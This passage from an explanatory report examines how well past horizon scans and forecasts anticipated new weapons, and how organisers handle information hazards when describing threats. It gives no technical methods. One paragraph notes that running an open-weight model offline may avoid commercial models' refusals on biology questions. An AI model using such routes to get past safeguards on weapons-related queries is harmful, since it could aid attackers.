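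Muehlhauser has other doubts. Most forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody seemed to have a plan for checking their work. The studies aren't experiments, so they can't show which methods cause better forecasts. He also wasn't sure that other people's forecasts were similar enough to his own for him to learn anything from their record. This last doubt is the most serious for anyone looking for unknown weapons, because all the scored forecasts were about things somebody had already thought of.

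Two further problems, hindsight and the choice of sample, aren't on his list. Kott and Perconti's scientists already knew which systems existed when they interpreted brief statements from more than 20 years earlier. If a statement could mean two things and one of them had come true, it would be natural to choose that one. Kott and Perconti also had to drop works that gave too few technical details to score, but writers who give details may also be the ones who know most. They did combine several forecasters, so one unusually good forecaster couldn't account for the whole result.

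Organisers can prevent some of this if they prepare for later scoring when they make the list. Muehlhauser describes forecasts that name in advance who will judge whether an imprecise prediction came true, though he warns that this can be expensive. *Trouble on the horizon* recommends giving a rough timescale for each issue, partly so that reviewers can later see which issues rose in prominence when expected.

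The best-designed long-range study asked forecasters carefully worded questions in 1988 and 1997 about the probability of political events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. This suggests that specialists can help governments predict who will get a known weapon next. But nuclear weapons were more than 40 years old when the study began, and a weapon that doesn't exist yet would probably have few specialists to consult.

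### The first conservation scan, ten years on

A horizon scan gives no dates or probabilities for most of its items, so reviewers have to use a looser test, such as whether each issue became more important. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, did this for the 15 issues in the first annual conservation scan, from 2009. They reviewed what had happened to each issue and tracked how often it appeared in scientific papers and the news. They concluded that five issues had had widespread effects, six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect and three had not emerged.

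The five included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors, such as those in phones, to study the environment. Sutherland and Ockendon name changes in denitrifying bacteria, which return nitrogen from the soil to the air, as an issue that had not grown in importance.

This review avoids one problem with the military study, because nobody chose the 15 issues for being easy to score. But Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and "moderate" leaves plenty of room for judgement. The reviewers also asked 12 conservation organisations about the issues, with mixed results. They report that the share working on an issue had risen for nine of the 15 and fallen for the other six.

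An analysis of ten years of horizon scans found little evidence of a link between the panelists' expertise and the issues on the lists. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that a panel of biologists will see only biological threats, but it can't show what specialists who weren't invited would have suggested.

Warnings are harder to score than ordinary predictions. *Scanning the horizon for emerging environmental threats and opportunities* points out that an issue may fail to materialise because the scan drew attention to it in time. If a panel warned of a new weapon and governments built a defence so good that no attacker used the weapon, a reviewer ten years later might record the warning as a false alarm.

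### What the scores leave out

The ten-year review provides enough data to calculate the first scan's hit rate, the share of its issues that mattered. If "moderate" effects are enough, 11 of the 15 conservation issues mattered, or 73 percent. If only widespread effects count, 5 of the 15 did, or 33 percent. The review does not provide enough data to calculate the scan's coverage, the share of all important issues that it listed. That would also require the number of important conservation issues that emerged over the same ten years without being on the list, which nobody has published. If that number were 20, to use an invented figure, 31 issues would have mattered in all, and the coverage would be 11 ÷ 31, or 35 percent.

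| Unlisted issues that mattered (all invented) | Hit rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 100% |
| 4 | 73% | 73% |
| 20 | 73% | 35% |
| 100 | 73% | 10% |

The hit rate is the same in every row, so the usual kind of review, which measures only the hit rate, would give the same score to a scan that identified every coming development and one that missed nine tenths of them.

The conservation scan can't really be faulted for missing issues, since a list of 15 can't cover 31 however good the panel is. The British Ecological Society's *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010* said at the time that the list was not meant to be exhaustive. A longer list would usually have better coverage but a worse hit rate. If the panel had published 60 issues and caught 20 of those 31, its coverage would have risen to 65 percent while its hit rate fell to 33 percent. That might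 be a good trade for weapons, where one missed threat could do more harm than dozens of false alarms, provided the list is still short enough for people to read.

None of the scores for long-range forecasts in this section measures how many developments the forecasters missed. Albright's judges rated the innovations that Kahn and Wiener had listed, and Fye and colleagues checked events that someone had predicted. Kott and Perconti say they did not try to count the technologies their forecasters had missed. They call this a more profound limitation than the difficulties of scoring, because a country that fails to anticipate an important weapon "may face a catastrophic surprise". Seven years later, the published summary of their paper for NATO gave the 76 percent figure without that warning.

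One practical reason for the gap is that a reviewer can score a list by checking each item, but measuring coverage requires a second list of everything that turned out to matter. People will disagree about what belongs on that list and how finely to divide it. For example, counting armed drones as ten developments instead of one changes the coverage a great deal.

Ecologists deal with a similar problem when they count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what fraction of the next catch is marked. Two panels could apply the same method by scanning a field without consulting each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the second panel lists ten issues that later matter, and that five of them were also on the first panel's list. The first panel caught half of the second panel's successes, so its coverage may be about 50 percent. This only works if the panels are independent.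 Experts who read the same journals will tend to think of and miss the same things, which makes the coverage look better than it is. The estimate also leaves out ideas that would never occur to either panel.

The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) calls a forecast successful if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. By that standard, accuracy may not be the right test. A list with poor coverage could succeed if it led a government to prepare for one weapon it would otherwise have ignored, while a list with an excellent hit rate could fail if it contained only what officials already knew. When the National Academies reviewed one forecasting system, they found its results insightful but not particularly surprising, because it tended to stick to well-understood technologies and gave too little weight to wild cards.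 Sticking to familiar subjects helps a forecast achieve a high hit rate but makes it less likely to identify a weapon that nobody has thought of.

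## Did earlier searches for new kinds of weapon find the ones that mattered?

Governments and expert panels have rarely searched for entirely new kinds of weapon, so nobody can calculate a meaningful hit rate, but several searches are old enough to judge individually. The most ambitious was a Soviet attempt in 1975 to ban new weapons of mass destruction before anyone had built them. The examples it gave now look like false alarms. A warning about blinding lasers proved correct and led to a ban. Officials were unprepared for the attacks of September 2001 and for cheap armed drones, although other people had described both in advance. It is still too early to judge a 2003 CIA warning about engineered diseases.

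### The Soviet plan to ban weapons in advance

On September 23, 1975, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the United Nations to discuss a treaty against weapons that didn't exist yet. He wrote that science could now produce weapons of mass destruction even more dangerous than nuclear ones, but he didn't name any. The United Nations' *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (1975) contains his letter and a draft treaty. The draft doesn't list the banned weapons and has only a bracketed note that negotiators would specify them.

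Under the draft, each country would promise not to develop or manufacture these weapons or help anyone else to do so. If a kind of weapon emerged that the treaty didn't cover, member countries would negotiate about extending the ban, and any amendment would bind only the countries that accepted it. So an unforeseen weapon would probably have stayed legal until governments identified it and agreed to ban it, which is roughly what happens without a treaty.

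The draft also did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating would first consult it and could then complain to the UN Security Council, with evidence. It is hard to see what evidence a country could have offered about a weapon that nobody had described. The Soviet Union or any of the other four permanent members could also have vetoed an investigation.

According to Hansard (1977), the official record of Parliament, the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked the British government in January 1977 whether it would support the Soviet proposal, and he mentioned three classes of weapon as examples.

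| Class of weapon | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Infrasound that harms internal organs and changes behaviour | No publicly known weapon works this way; police forces and ships use powerful loudspeakers, but people can hear those |
| Radiation that affects the blood and the contents of cells | No publicly known weapon of mass destruction; the US military sent a microwave device that heats the skin to Afghanistan in 2010 but never used it there |
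| Genetic weapons that disrupt heredity | No publicly known weapon; the Soviet Union secretly altered germs to make them more dangerous |

A specialist in acoustics could have pointed out at the time that an infrasound weapon small enough to move would spread its sound in all directions, including towards its operators. Infrasound is sound below about 20 hertz, too low for most people to hear. A source has to be considerably wider than one wavelength to send sound in a narrow beam. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so a 10-hertz wave is about 34 metres long. The physicist Jürgen Altmann reviewed the claims about acoustic weapons in 2001 and also found no good evidence for the dramatic effects they were claimed to have on the body.

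The genetic example was closer to a real danger, which the Soviet government itself was creating. In the early 1970s it had begun a secret programme to use genetic engineering to make biological weapons. The programme was meant to alter germs, not damage human heredity, so it doesn't quite match the example. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force in March 1975, and in his letter six months later Gromyko praised it as one of the great achievements of recent years. The secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

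None of the three classes has become a weapon of mass destruction in 51 years. The warning can't have prevented them, because no treaty followed.

### Why Western governments wanted the weapons identified

The British minister John Tomlinson told Allaun that the government shared the aim in principle but doubted that a "single all-embracing convention" would lead to an effective agreement. The General Assembly had passed the subject to the disarmament conference in Geneva, which had not yet managed to define it. Western governments preferred a separate treaty for each new weapon once someone had identified it.

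They had a good practical argument. A government can't check whether its rivals are obeying a ban unless it knows what to look for. A vague ban might also cover civilian research, or let each side accuse the other of almost anything. The UN already had a vague definition of weapons of mass destruction. Its 1948 wording, quoted in an Air University paper from the US Air Force, covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons and any others "comparable in destructive effect". According to the paper, American officials have since stretched the term so far that it no longer gives clear guidance.

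But a treaty can cover some weapons that nobody has identified. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to poisons that chemists haven't discovered, which works because everyone knows roughly what a poison is. The Soviet proposal was meant to do the same for classes of weapon that nobody could describe.

Another partial answer is Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each member to check whether a new weapon would break international law before adopting it. Nobody has to foresee the weapon, because the check happens when a government has one to examine. But each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and the reviews don't cover terrorists' weapons.

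Identifying a weapon doesn't guarantee a treaty. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but the talks never produced a treaty. In 2023 the General Assembly passed a resolution against using radiological weapons by 164 votes to 4, with 13 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023). The United Nations recorded Russia as voting against it.

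### Half a century on the UN's agenda

The Soviet proposal is still on the UN's agenda, and Belarus now sponsors it. The General Assembly has returned to the subject every three years since 1996. In *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017), the General Assembly kept the Soviet title but took the Western position from the 1970s. It asked the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva only to keep the matter under review and, when necessary, recommend negotiations on "identified types" of weapon.

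According to Reaching Critical Will, the resolution passed in 2023 by 174 votes to 3 in the Assembly's disarmament committee and by 180 to 3 in the full Assembly, with one abstention each time. On November 4, 2026, Belarus's foreign ministry announced that 177 countries had supported the new version in committee. The ministry said that Russia, China, Kazakhstan and Pakistan were among its 20 co-authors, according to the state publisher's report in SB News, *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*. Life.ru's *177 стран ООН поддержали резолюцию о запрете нового оружия массового уничтожения* (2026), the Russian report of the announcement, gives no figures for votes against or abstentions. The total of 177 is believable because it is close to the 2023 result.

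Near-unanimity is easy to reach here because the resolution doesn't oblige any country to give up a weapon or a research programme. The Geneva conference also takes decisions by consensus and hasn't completed a treaty on any subject since 1996. But the resolution does keep a place on the agenda where a government that discovers a new kind of weapon can warn the others.

### Blinding lasers

Engineers already knew how to make blinding lasers when international discussion of them began. By the 1980s, soldiers routinely used lasers to measure distances, and these could accidentally injure people's eyes. Several armies were also working on lasers designed to injure them. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four meetings between 1989 and 1991, at which eye doctors, military specialists,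 psychologists and lawyers discussed what the weapons could do and whether existing law covered them.

In October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban still allows range-finders and lasers that dazzle people temporarily. By then, a Chinese company was already offering a blinding laser for sale. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same month, shortly before it was due to go into production.

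The warning about blinding lasers was right that the weapon was feasible and that armies were interested in it. It is harder to show that the ban stopped armies from adopting it. None has openly done so since, but that may be because commanders decided that it added little to ordinary guns, or worried about their own soldiers' eyes.

The case supports the Western argument of the 1970s. The experts could examine particular devices and known injuries, and governments went from the first warning to a ban in nine years. But it isn't much of a model for exploratory scanning, because prototypes already existed and nobody had to imagine the weapon. A group that waits for a prototype may have very little time to act if the weapon is cheap to copy.

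### The CIA's panel of biologists

In November 2003 the CIA published a two-page paper called *The Darker Bioweapons Future*. It summarised a discussion among life scientists whom the National Academy of Sciences had brought together for the agency. The panel thought biologists' growing understanding of how the body works could help someone engineer diseases worse than any known to medicine. Some might act slowly, so victims would mistake the attack for a natural illness.

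The scientists also expected intelligence agencies to have trouble noticing such a programme, because someone engineering a disease could use much the same equipment and knowledge as a drug company, whereas a nuclear programme needs unusual materials and large plants. The panel wanted biologists and intelligence officers to work together much more closely.

Twenty-three years later, nobody is publicly known to have used a disease of this kind. The paper gave no dates or probabilities, so events couldn't easily prove it wrong. Its point about detection has held up better, and the OPCW's group on AI reached a similar conclusion about chemical weapons in 2026.

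The panel's idea wasn't new, since the Soviet programme had already pursued it for almost two decades. The CIA's record at the time was a reason for caution. When the agency published this warning, American inspectors in Iraq were failing to find the biological weapons it had said were there.

### The attacks of September 2001

The Soviet proposal and the CIA's paper warned of things that haven't happened. The September 2001 attacks did happen, and Condoleezza Rice, then the president's national security adviser, later said that no one could have imagined terrorists using planes as missiles. Allison (2010) replies in *A Failure to Imagine the Worst* that such statements describe our minds, not what is objectively possible.

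Published reports did not always include the threats that experts had considered. In October 2001 the *Washington Post* reported that a panel of terrorism experts working for the Pentagon in 1993 had discussed how someone might fly an airliner into a national landmark. The panel left the idea out of its published report. In 1994, hijackers seized a French airliner in Algiers, and French investigators came to believe they planned to crash it in Paris. Researchers at the Library of Congress wrote in a 1999 report for the US government that al-Qaeda might crash an aircraft full of explosives into the Pentagon, the CIA's headquarters or the White House.

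The experts on the 1993 panel had already imagined this kind of attack, and officials set up the same kind of exercise again after the attacks. The failure came later than the panel, when officials had to pick this idea out and act on it, although the commission that investigated the attacks blamed a failure of imagination. Airlines still trained their crews on the assumption that hijackers wanted to negotiate. But officials had also heard about many other possible attacks, including ones with chemical and biological weapons, and nothing showed that this was the one that would happen.

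### Cheap armed drones

Drones are a better example of a new weapon than the 2001 hijackings, which used an existing machine in a new way. RAND's panel left armed drones off its list in 1964, but by the 1990s several writers on future warfare expected them. Most armies still failed to prepare for small, cheap drones that anybody could buy. In late 2016 the Islamic State group used commercial drones to drop grenades on Iraqi troops in Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, who led American special forces, called this his most daunting problem of the year and said that for a time small-arms fire was the only available response.

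People foresaw the threat from drones but often misjudged what kind of attack they would be used for. In 2004, the Russian arms control researcher Eugene Miasnikov published a report on terrorists' possible use of drones. But much of the official worry in those years was about chemical or biological attacks. In October 2002, President Bush warned that Iraq had a growing fleet of aircraft, some without pilots, that could spread chemical or biological agents over wide areas. The drones that later changed the wars in Iraq and Ukraine mostly carried ordinary explosives.

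### Do imagined weapons distract from real ones?

Arnold and Mauroni argue that a government preoccupied with what technology might make possible will be unprepared for weapons its enemies already use. Their leading example is chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russian forces use it in Ukraine, while biological weapons made with AI get most of the headlines. In July 2025 the Dutch defence minister linked Russian chemical weapons to at least three Ukrainian deaths, and said that more than 2,500 people injured on the battlefield had reported symptoms.

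They describe a cycle that began after 2001. Speculative scenarios took over the debate, and then real attacks caught the government off guard. It improvised a military response, and a commission explained why the government had been unprepared.

The history of drones partly supports them, because the feared germ-spraying drone got a president's attention years before the grenade-dropping one did. Syria fits less well, because President Obama saw the danger coming and still had no good answer to it. He publicly warned the Syrian government against using chemical weapons in August 2012, a year before its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus.

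To prove that imagined weapons crowd out real ones, Arnold and Mauroni would need to show officials moving money or staff from real threats to imagined ones. They mostly show cuts to expert bodies, which weaken work on both. Headlines also don't show how governments spend their budgets, since a defence ministry can worry about chloropicrin while newspapers write about AI.

Giving more weight to data on weapons in use, as Arnold and Mauroni recommend, would have failed in 2001. Al-Qaeda had attacked American embassies with truck bombs in 1998 and a warship with a boat full of explosives in 2000. An analyst who relied on those attacks would have recommended stronger barriers and more guards, and the 1993 panel's scenario of an airliner used as a weapon would have looked like the kind of fanciful idea that Arnold and Mauroni want people to ignore.

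The two kinds of preparation also overlap. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* makes a similar complaint about stories in which a cyberattack brings down a whole society. It argues that such stories push governments towards control, militarisation and centralisation, and recommends resilience and decentralisation instead. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers can cope better with a storm, ordinary ransomware or a new kind of attack. A gas mask that protects against chloropicrin may well protect against an agent nobody has made yet. The two kinds of preparation conflict most when a defence works against only one imagined weapon, such as a vaccine for a single engineered germ.

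### Weapons depend on organisations as well as ideas

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who have interviewed many former weapons scientists, argue that analysts assume published science and the right equipment lead almost automatically to a biological weapon. They think analysts therefore pay too little attention to the social conditions of the work, such as whether a team stays together, whether its members trust each other, and whether the managers understand science.

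Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that had to produce an anthrax weapon scientists elsewhere had already developed. The staff had written instructions, plenty of money and help from people who had done the work before, but they still needed several years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but all its attempts at biological attacks failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of this to secrecy and poor management. The cult did make sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the sarin was impure and took a large investment to produce.

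Scenarios about nuclear war have a similar gap. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, argues that scenario writers work out what a country could do with nuclear weapons but avoid asking what political purpose that would serve. Nuclear-armed states have been through dozens of wars and crises since 1945 without using the weapons, although in scenarios they often use them.

This objection explains only some of the outcomes of the older searches. It fits the Soviet biological programme, which had every resource a government could provide and still found the work slow. It has little to do with infrasound, which failed because of physics, or with blinding lasers, which engineers could build without much trouble. It also doesn't apply to the attacks of September 2001, because the hijackers needed discipline and some flying lessons but didn't have to build a weapon.

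The objection is therefore strongest for weapons that take years of skilled laboratory work, but AI might weaken it there. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew their evidence from human teams without AI, and the missile builders in Yemen have since used AI in place of some engineers. But an AI system can't easily build trust within a secret organisation or give it competent leaders, so it is still worth asking, for each item on a list of threats, who would do the work and what would make them give up.

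### Can a government wait for evidence?

People who defend studying imagined threats reply that the worst ones are too rare and too severe to wait for data. Suppose the chance that someone uses a certain new weapon is 1 in 1,000 each year. The chance of no attack in the 51 years since Gromyko's letter would then be 0.999^51, or about 95 percent. If the yearly chance were 5 percent, the chance of no attack would be about 7 percent. Half a century without an attack is therefore good evidence against the higher figure but almost none against the lower one.

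The lower figure could still matter. If the weapon would kill a million people, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year averages 1,000 deaths a year. A government that took the threat seriously only after the first attack would be too late to save the people it killed.

Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes one way to plan without data when the odds of a threat are nearly impossible to calculate, and it treats wars fought with AI as such a case. Planners can stop estimating the odds and instead imagine outcomes that nobody expects and ask how bad each would be. This avoids false precision, but planners then can't tell a 1 in 1,000 threat from a 1 in 1,000,000 one, which matters when they have to divide up a budget.

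Some officials have gone further and treated a small chance as a certainty. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, criticises the "1% doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which held that if there was a 1 percent chance that terrorists were getting a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as if they certainly were. A government that applied this rule to 20 separate threats, each with a 1 percent chance, would prepare for 20 catastrophes when it should expect, on average, a fifth of one. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, makes the same criticism, and when a conference moderator asked the speakers for their nightmare scenarios, he answered that his was people continuing to talk about theirs.

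False alarms can also do much more damage than wasting a research budget. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons Iraq no longer had. The argument about rare threats therefore justifies research, detectors and general preparations, which cost little if the threat turns out to be imaginary, but it only weakly supports drastic steps.

There can be evidence about a new kind of weapon even when no one has attacked with it. A Stanley Center policy brief objects to the argument that anything is possible because experts once dismissed flight and atomic energy. Nuclear weapons surprised the public in 1945 because the government had kept them secret, but physicists who followed the field already knew about the science behind them. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power before anyone had demonstrated fission.

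Someone judging an imagined weapon can look for the same kind of evidence by asking whether each scientific step works and how much of it people have already done. In 1975 this test would have counted heavily against infrasound weapons and much less against engineered germs. Biologists relied on this kind of evidence in 2024 when they warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody had made.

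## Can imagining a new weapon help someone build it, and how is that risk handled?

Before biologists warned about mirror bacteria in 2024, they had to decide whether it was safe to give the warning at all. Anyone who runs an exercise on future weapons faces a similar decision, because a clear description of a threat can help an attacker as well as a defender. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued more than 30 ways in which spreading true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of them matter most for weapons:

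- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a bomb.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb might be all the guidance a capable physicist needs.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public.

A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others. If an organiser deletes the technical appendix from a report, the idea is still there. A possibility known only to specialists becomes more dangerous when a minister repeats it on television.

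In 1964, the US government laboratory at Livermore tested how far people could get without secret data. It hired young physicists who had never seen classified weapons research and asked them to design a nuclear bomb. Within three years they had a design that experts considered credible. They already knew that a bomb was possible, so they didn't have to wonder whether the work was worth starting. But they didn't have to build it, and getting the nuclear material would have been the hardest part of a real programme.

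Attention matters because an attacker has trouble choosing among so many ways to do harm. Suppose there were 1,000 ways, and a panel published the ten it feared most. An attacker who trusted the panel could ignore the other 990. As Bostrom points out, the better defenders are at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. A list full of false alarms would waste the attacker's time as well as the defenders'.

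*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes how press coverage can spread the implications of research. After scientists published a paper on assembling a horse virus in the laboratory, journalists explained what the work implied for more dangerous viruses, informing many people who would never have read the paper.

Bostrom set out only to classify these harms. He didn't try to work out how common they are or whether the benefits of knowledge outweigh them.

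### The al-Qaeda memo

Attackers rarely explain where they got their ideas, but Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, did so in an April 1999 memo to its military chief about chemical and biological weapons. The memo was on a computer that al-Qaeda's leaders had used, which the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought in Kabul in late 2001. Al-Zawahiri wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying about how easy they were to make. American officials had been voicing such worries in public. In 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in a city the size of Washington.

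The memo is good evidence of how Zawahiri saw the matter, since he was writing privately to a colleague, but weaker evidence of what caused the programme. He was arguing for the weapons, and the enemy's fear of them helped his case. He also can't have been quite right that al-Qaeda had only just noticed them. A former member told an American court in 2001 that the group had taken an interest in chemical weapons in Sudan years before the memo, and newspapers around the world had reported Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in 1995.

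The warnings also understated how hard these weapons are to make. There is no public evidence that al-Qaeda ever had a usable biological weapon. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the false claim that the weapons were easy to make wasn't strictly one. Officials who exaggerated may have made the weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda while also encouraging it to waste its time.

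Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, also say that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's programme, though they cite a 2002 magazine article and not the memo. They add that when governments publicly renounced biological weapons at Geneva in 1925, Japan concluded that the Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Japan then developed them and used them in the Second World War.

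These cases suggest that a public warning can encourage a weapons programme, but they don't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing. Zawahiri was reacting to repeated public statements, so his memo is a better argument against alarming speeches than against closed workshops.

### Who would learn anything new?

Whether an idea is worth hiding depends on who might use it. Lewis and colleagues point out that, even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, while one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. If the only likely attackers are a few skilled organisations, they probably know the easy ideas already or will soon think of them, so publishing these ideas mainly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy idea may be worth withholding, because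 a lot of them would never think of it themselves.

They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A single piece of information helps less when many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be tacit knowledge, in which case a list of threats helps someone build a weapon much less than it seems to.

The risk of describing a weapon can also change with time. An idea that needs expensive equipment today may need only cheap equipment in five years, so Lewis and colleagues advise people to consider future hazards as well as present ones. This is particularly important for scans of AI and weapons, because if AI replaces some of the skilled people an attacker needs, a description that was harmless when the panel met could become useful while it is still on the organiser's website.

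### The unilateralist's curse

A careful organiser can't stop other people from publishing the same idea. Suppose ten groups have each thought of the same dangerous idea, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, even though every group means well. With 20 groups it would be about 88 percent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

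One remedy is for the groups to agree not to publish an idea until several of them think it is safe. But under a strict rule, one nervous group can block a useful warning. The table is based on the assumption that each group also has a 10 percent chance of judging a safe idea to be dangerous.

| Groups out of ten that must approve | Chance of releasing a dangerous idea | Chance of withholding a safe one |
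|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | Almost none |
| Two | 26% | Almost none |
| Six | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten | Almost none | 65% |

Majority voting does well in the table only because the groups make their mistakes independently. If the ten groups were really two camps of five, with the groups in each camp always agreeing, a majority vote would release a dangerous idea 1 percent of the time, nearly 70 times as often as in the table, and withhold a safe one 19 percent of the time. The groups would also have to find each other and share the idea before voting, and each conversation is another chance for it to leak.

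Publishing an idea by mistake is harder to correct than withholding one, because a group can publish later but can't take an idea back. Lewis and colleagues likewise treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. The argument for waiting is weaker when an attack may come soon, since a warning is no use after the attack.

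### What each safeguard costs

Many workshops follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. People can then suggest alarming ideas without being publicly named, but the rule does nothing to stop those ideas from spreading. It also makes claims harder to judge, because readers can't tell whether a warning came from a weapons inspector or from someone who sells detectors.

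Organisers can restrict an exercise to people a government has vetted. Vetting can take months, and it tends to exclude foreigners and people with unusual careers, who may be the most likely to think of something different. Mixing vetted and unvetted people on a panel also causes problems, as RAND found in 1964 when those who knew secrets had to hold back. And vetting doesn't always work. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial.

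Another approach is to publish only the general class of threat and withhold the details. This guards against data hazards, but if an attacker lacks only the idea, publishing the general class still reveals it. The published version may also be too vague for defenders to use, and outside experts can't judge whether the threat is plausible if it omits the reasoning.

Scientists can also publish a result and withhold the method. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did this with its toxic molecules, though the experts who reviewed the paper could see the details. Its software was built on tools similar to ones anybody could download, so a skilled reader might have been able to reconstruct much of the method. The company recommended that developers keep such models on their own servers and let people use them through a controlled connection, so the developers can see what each user requests.

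Withholding information about a danger can make it harder to assess. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. They got permission to publish without the genetic sequence, because no treatment existed. But leaving out the sequence also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues think that sharing more information, at least with some people, would probably have been better. They considered the toxin more suitable for spreading terror than for killing huge numbers of people, so they thought disclosure was less risky.

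People who find software flaws often tell the company that makes the software privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and publish later. This works well when one company can fix the problem, but less well if whoever is told has another use for the flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, kept a flaw in Microsoft's Windows to itself for years. After someone stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, Russia used the tool in the 2017 cyberattack that hit Maersk.

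Governments can also classify information. Since 1985, American policy has been to leave basic research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify the exceptions. Lewis and colleagues note that critics consider classification and export controls poorly suited to biology, where the same finding may help someone make a drug or a weapon. Classification is also difficult to apply after a result has been announced. In September 2011 a Dutch virologist told a conference that his laboratory had made a bird flu virus more contagious among mammals. The US government's biosecurity advisers then recommended withholding the details of his work and of a similar study. Months of publicity followed, which showed people who had never heard of the research which papers worried the American government. The advisers then changed their minds, and journals published both papers in 2012.

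In 1979, the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The case made the article famous. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and the magazine then printed the article. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression like this can lead an enemy to conclude that an idea must be valuable.

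Organisers who brainstorm with AI need further limits. When a panel types its ideas into a commercial model, it gives them to another company, which may store them. The model's safeguards may also block questions about biology but not drones, which would skew the list towards the threats that worried its developer least. An organiser could run an open-weight model on an isolated computer, which keeps the ideas away from other companies and may avoid the refusals. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and people could still copy the list from that computer. A developer could instead give vetted teams a commercial model with fewer restrictions, but it would have to decide which teams to trust.

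Defenders can sometimes use a dangerous list without seeing it. Esvelt suggests that DNA makers could check their orders against an encrypted list of hazardous sequences. The company would get a warning if an order matched, but nobody could easily read the list. A similar system might work for other goods attackers have to buy, though it can't help a hospital or a city plan for an attack.

### What published scans leave out

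Readers of a published list can't tell what its organisers withheld. In the 2017 bioengineering scan, Wintle and colleagues do warn that they aren't listing the most important issues. They say they left some issues out because those issues fitted the paper's aims less well, not because they mattered less. Some were left out because bioengineers already knew them well, such as the extreme risk from small groups with malicious intentions and growing resources. Anyone who read the final 20 as a ranking of dangers would therefore miss one that the panel thought too familiar to include.

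Some misuse does appear openly. In 2020, Kemp and colleagues listed the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain, and described what a government might want from them, such as a more obedient population. A diplomat can see from this why the subject matters for the treaty on chemical weapons, but a chemist would not learn what to make. The organisers of both scans left the final issues unranked because they worried about giving too much weight to small differences in score. Leaving out the ranking also gives an attacker a little less guidance.

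Lewis and colleagues see a middle course between publishing everything and hiding it. Scientists can report a discovery without pointing out how someone might misuse it, or write in technical language that other specialists will understand. They admit that such measures have drawbacks and may stop working as scientific writing becomes easier to follow. Anyone can already ask an AI model to explain a technical paper, so jargon probably protects much less than it did in 2018. A horizon scan for weapons can't really use this approach, because its purpose is to point out possible misuse.

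Leaving a threat out of a report can also hide it from the people who need to prepare for it. Someone who helped write the Pentagon's 1993 report on terrorism later said that defence officials had asked the panel to omit the airliner scenario, partly because they thought nobody would believe it. Publishing it might have changed nothing, because officials ignored many other warnings, but airlines and pilots could at least have read it.

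Lewis and colleagues recommend deciding, before the work begins, how to handle hazardous results. For an exercise on weapons, this could mean giving every report a restricted annex, even when there is little to put in it. If organisers added an annex only when they found something frightening, an attacker who learned that a report had one would know they had found something.

### The case for telling people

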